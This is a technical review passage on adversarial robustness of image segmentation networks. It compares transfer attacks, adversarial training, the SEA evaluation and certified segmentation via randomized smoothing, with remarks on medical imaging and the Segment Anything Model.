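*Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) showed that attacks can overcome two other obstacles, overfitting to the network they were made on and changes in image scale. Perturbations made on a network with a ResNet backbone began to overfit after about five steps, and further steps made them less harmful to other networks. With a VGG backbone, this did not happen even after 10,000 steps. In the test of scale, a VGG-based network scored 1.0% mIoU under a perturbation at full size, but 50.7% after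 the image was shrunk to half size.

Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of 1,000 steps. Perturbations made this way on the VGG-based network lowered the score of a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone from 78.2% to 9.7%. Perturbations made without the resizing lowered it to 32.0%.

Ordinary attacks still transferred poorly in many tests. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports this for PGD and FGSM and proposes an ensemble attack instead. *TranSegPGD* (2023) gives more weight to pixels whose predicted probabilities have moved furthest from those on the clean image. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop the perturbation from relying on context by dividing the image into 16 cells, keeping a random rectangle in each and blacking out the rest. Each attack step uses five such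 versions of the image.

The table compares these attacks with FSPGD, which targets a network's internal features. In every row, the source is a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the target is a normally trained DeepLabv3 or DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone. The values are the target's mIoU on VOC in percent.

| New attack | Clean | After ordinary attack | After new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
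| Dynamic scaling | 80.6 | 39.0 | 18.6 |
| TranSegPGD | 80.6 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| FSPGD | 82.9 | 59.4 | 16.8 |
| SegTrans | 75.6 | 36.6 | 17.5 |

Three of the four attacks remove most of the target's mIoU, so the early belief no longer holds for normally trained networks of this kind. But the gains can't be compared between rows, because ordinary PGD leaves 38.6% in the TranSegPGD paper and 59.4% in the FSPGD paper, even though both list the same radius, step size and number of steps for it.

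Song and colleagues' comparison probably also underrates dynamic scaling. It left 35.5% in their test, almost twice the original result. Their default is ten steps, while Gu and colleagues used 1,000.

SegTrans also makes larger changes than PGD under the same limit of 8 units. Song and colleagues' image-distortion scores imply a typical change of about 7.5 units per colour value for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD. Some of SegTrans's advantage may therefore come from using more of the permitted range, not from hiding parts of the image.

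An attack's strength against its source network is a poor predictor of how well it transfers to other networks. In tests by Park and colleagues, RP-PGD reduced the source PSPNet to 0.4% mIoU but the DeepLabv3 only to 70.0%. Plain PGD reduced them to 7.7% and 59.4%, respectively.

Differences in architecture still give some protection. On Cityscapes, FSPGD perturbations made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the score of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone from 65.7% to 5.1%, but lowered that of the transformer-based Mask2Former only from 68.2% to 47.3%.

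### Why surviving a transferred attack proves little

Croce and colleagues tested their robust Segmenter for ADE20K against transferred attacks, which they made using masked cross-entropy on two other Segmenters, one trained normally and one trained adversarially from an ordinary backbone. The table compares these attacks with SEA, their combination of three direct attacks. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in percent. Without an attack, the robust network scores 69.1% pixel accuracy and 28.7% mIoU.

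| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the normally trained Segmenter | 68.8 / 28.3 | 68.6 / 28.0 | 68.3 / 27.8 |
| From the adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3 / 26.0 | 63.1 / 23.8 | 57.4 / 19.9 |
| SEA, directly on the robust network | 55.3 / 14.9 | 33.3 / 5.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

Perturbations from the normally trained network do almost no damage, even at 12/255. Those from the adversarially trained one do more, perhaps because the two robust networks rely on more similar features. Both are far weaker than the direct attack. At 12/255, the network keeps more than two-thirds of its mIoU under the transfer attacks but almost none under SEA, so the transfer results alone would greatly overstate its robustness.

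These results are more useful as a check on SEA than as further support for the networks' robustness, which is how Croce and colleagues present them. If distorted gradients had hidden the harmful directions, perturbations from another network might have done more damage than the direct attack, as they did in some early tests of DDC-AT. Here they did much less damage. The check covers only one attack loss and two source networks, both with the same architecture as the target. It does not include attacks designed to transfer, such as FSPGD or SegTrans.

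A good score against perturbations made on other networks cannot make up for a poor score under direct attack, because an attacker who knows the target's weights can use either method.

Transfer scores can greatly overstate the robustness of networks trained with the older recipes. Gu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC that scored 73.5% on clean images, 66.9% under dynamic-scaling attacks transferred from the VGG-based network, and 64.4% under those from a normally trained PSPNet. It was apparently trained on mixed batches, as in the work of Xu and colleagues. Other PSPNets trained with that recipe on VOC labeled almost no pixels correctly under strong direct attacks.

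A better choice of source network can expose some of this weakness. The DDC-AT DeepLabv3 fell to 14.9% mIoU on VOC when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained PSPNet. SegTrans also reduced DeepLabV3+ networks trained on FGSM or SegPGD examples to below 40% on VOC. A defender cannot know which source an attacker will choose, so a few transfer tests do not show that a network is safe, even against attackers who lack its weights.

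### Larger changes, patches and image corruption

Robustness extends only a short way beyond the training radius. Croce and colleagues trained their robust VOC UPerNet at 4/255. Under SEA, it still labels 71.7% of pixels correctly at 8/255, slightly less than the 74% it would score by labelling every pixel as background, but only 28.1% at 12/255.

Some of their other robust networks do even worse at 12/255. The VOC PSPNet keeps 12.9% pixel accuracy and 1.4% mIoU, and the ADE20K UPerNet keeps 3.1% and 0.4%. No published experiment shows whether training at 12/255 would prevent this collapse or how much it would lower accuracy on clean images.

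The distance measure determines which perturbations are allowed. A limit on the ℓ2 distance restricts only the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can make large changes to a few values if the others change little. A network trained against small changes to every value may never have seen such images.

The published ℓ2 tests cover mainly the early mixed-batch networks, and the networks that withstand SEA do not appear to have published ℓ2 scores. In the SegPGD experiments, the DDC-AT PSPNet kept 45.4% mIoU on VOC under an ℓ2 attack, but it later fell to zero under SEA with the usual limit. The ranking of training methods can also depend on the measure, as it did for PGD and SegPGD training in the same experiments.

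Patches differ even more from the training attack. An attacker might put a printed poster beside a road and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels would cover 4.5% of a VOC crop, but its colours could change by up to 255 units. Because a segmentation network uses context, the patch might also change the predicted labels outside its area. Croce and colleagues treat patches as a separate threat model and cite work by Nesti and colleagues on driving scenes, but SEA does not test patch attacks.

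Ordinary corruption, such as blur, fog or sensor noise, can change colour values by far more than 8 units, although no attacker chooses the changes. Adversarial training might help if it teaches a network to ignore fine texture, but it might also hurt, because the network may then have less information left when fog removes the larger details. Testing the robust UPerNets on corrupted images would take little compute, since it requires no attack.

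### What a certificate promises

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that adversarially trained networks come without guarantees. Their alternative surrounds an existing network with random noise. The method, SegCertify, segments many copies of an image, each with different noise, and counts the labels that each pixel receives. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the rule for pixel i as

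$$g_i(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \Pr\big(f_i(x+\eta)=c\big) > \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where f is the original network, c is the most common label at that pixel, η is the noise and σ is its standard deviation. The threshold τ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 0.75. If a pixel in the middle of a road receives the label "road" in 95% of the noisy copies, the method returns "road". If a pixel on the outline of a car receives "car" in 60% of them, the method abstains. (In practice, the method has to allow for sampling error, so the observed share must be somewhat above τ.)

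The guarantee works because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. If a label's probability is above τ, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can push it below one half, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The label therefore stays the most common one. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains that this holds for all the certified pixels with a chosen confidence, 1 − α, because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample.

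SegCertify is workable for large images because it abstains on uncertain pixels and certifies the rest. Among some 224,000 pixels, a few will almost always lie on an uncertain edge. If a single radius had to cover every pixel, those few could shrink it to almost nothing.

If a pixel's label is validly certified, no attack within the certified radius can change it. A score measured with one attack can fall under a stronger one, as when SEA reduced DDC-AT from an apparent 34% mIoU to zero. But a certificate shows only that a label is stable, and the label can still be wrong, so a useful score must count the pixels that are both certified and correct.

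The certified perturbations are also much smaller overall than those used in adversarial training. With σ = 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 units on the 0–255 scale) and τ = 0.75, the radius R is 0.17, or 43 units. Within that radius, an attacker could change one red value by 43 units, or all 671,000 values of a VOC crop by about 0.05 units each. An attack at 4/255 that changes every value by 4 units has a length of nearly 3,300 units, about 76 times the certified radius. Certifying against it with the same τ would require noise 76 times stronger, which would make the image unrecognizable.

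The robust UPerNet's 88.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255 was measured against specific attacks, so it is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under perturbations that matter in practice. A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy, but for a much smaller range of changes spread over the image. It also applies to the smoothed network, which needs many passes per image at inference, while an adversarially trained network needs only one.

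The two methods can be combined. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work that improved certified results for classifiers by adding adversarial training to the noise training. Other researchers have tried to certify more pixels or apply smoothing in new fields. The hierarchical method of 2024 groups related classes, so a pixel whose predicted label varies between "car" and "truck" might still be certified as a vehicle. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) uses diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise, and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to medical images.

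### Medical images and the Segment Anything Model

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to medical segmentation. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes LNG-SWR, an add-on that works with or without adversarial training, and reports better results than baseline networks on three medical datasets. It describes adversarial training as training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. On VOC and Cityscapes, networks trained on such mixtures looked robust until researchers tested them with stronger attacks, so gains over this baseline need the same test.

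*Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) considers adversarial training for networks that learn from data without collecting it in one place, and warns that robustness may reduce segmentation accuracy. The choice of score is especially important for thin instruments, because an attack can erase a catheter that covers 1% of an X-ray image and still leave 99% pixel accuracy.

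The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever a user indicates with a prompt, such as a point or a box, instead of assigning every pixel a class from a fixed list. An attacker may have to succeed without knowing the prompt, and a defence tested with point prompts may fail with boxes. Attackers can also make perturbations on an ordinary segmentation network and use them against SAM. *TranSegPGD* did this with a PSPNet and reports that its method strengthened the perturbations' effect on SAM.

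Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied SAM's adversarial robustness in *Robust SAM*. The similarly named RobustSAM concerns degraded images, not attacks. New attacks on promptable models were still appearing in September 2026, when *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) came out. Scores for SAM or medical networks cannot be compared directly with those of the robust UPerNets, because the tasks, images and attacks all differ. A fair test of any of these networks would need long direct attacks with several losses and, for SAM, several kinds of prompt.
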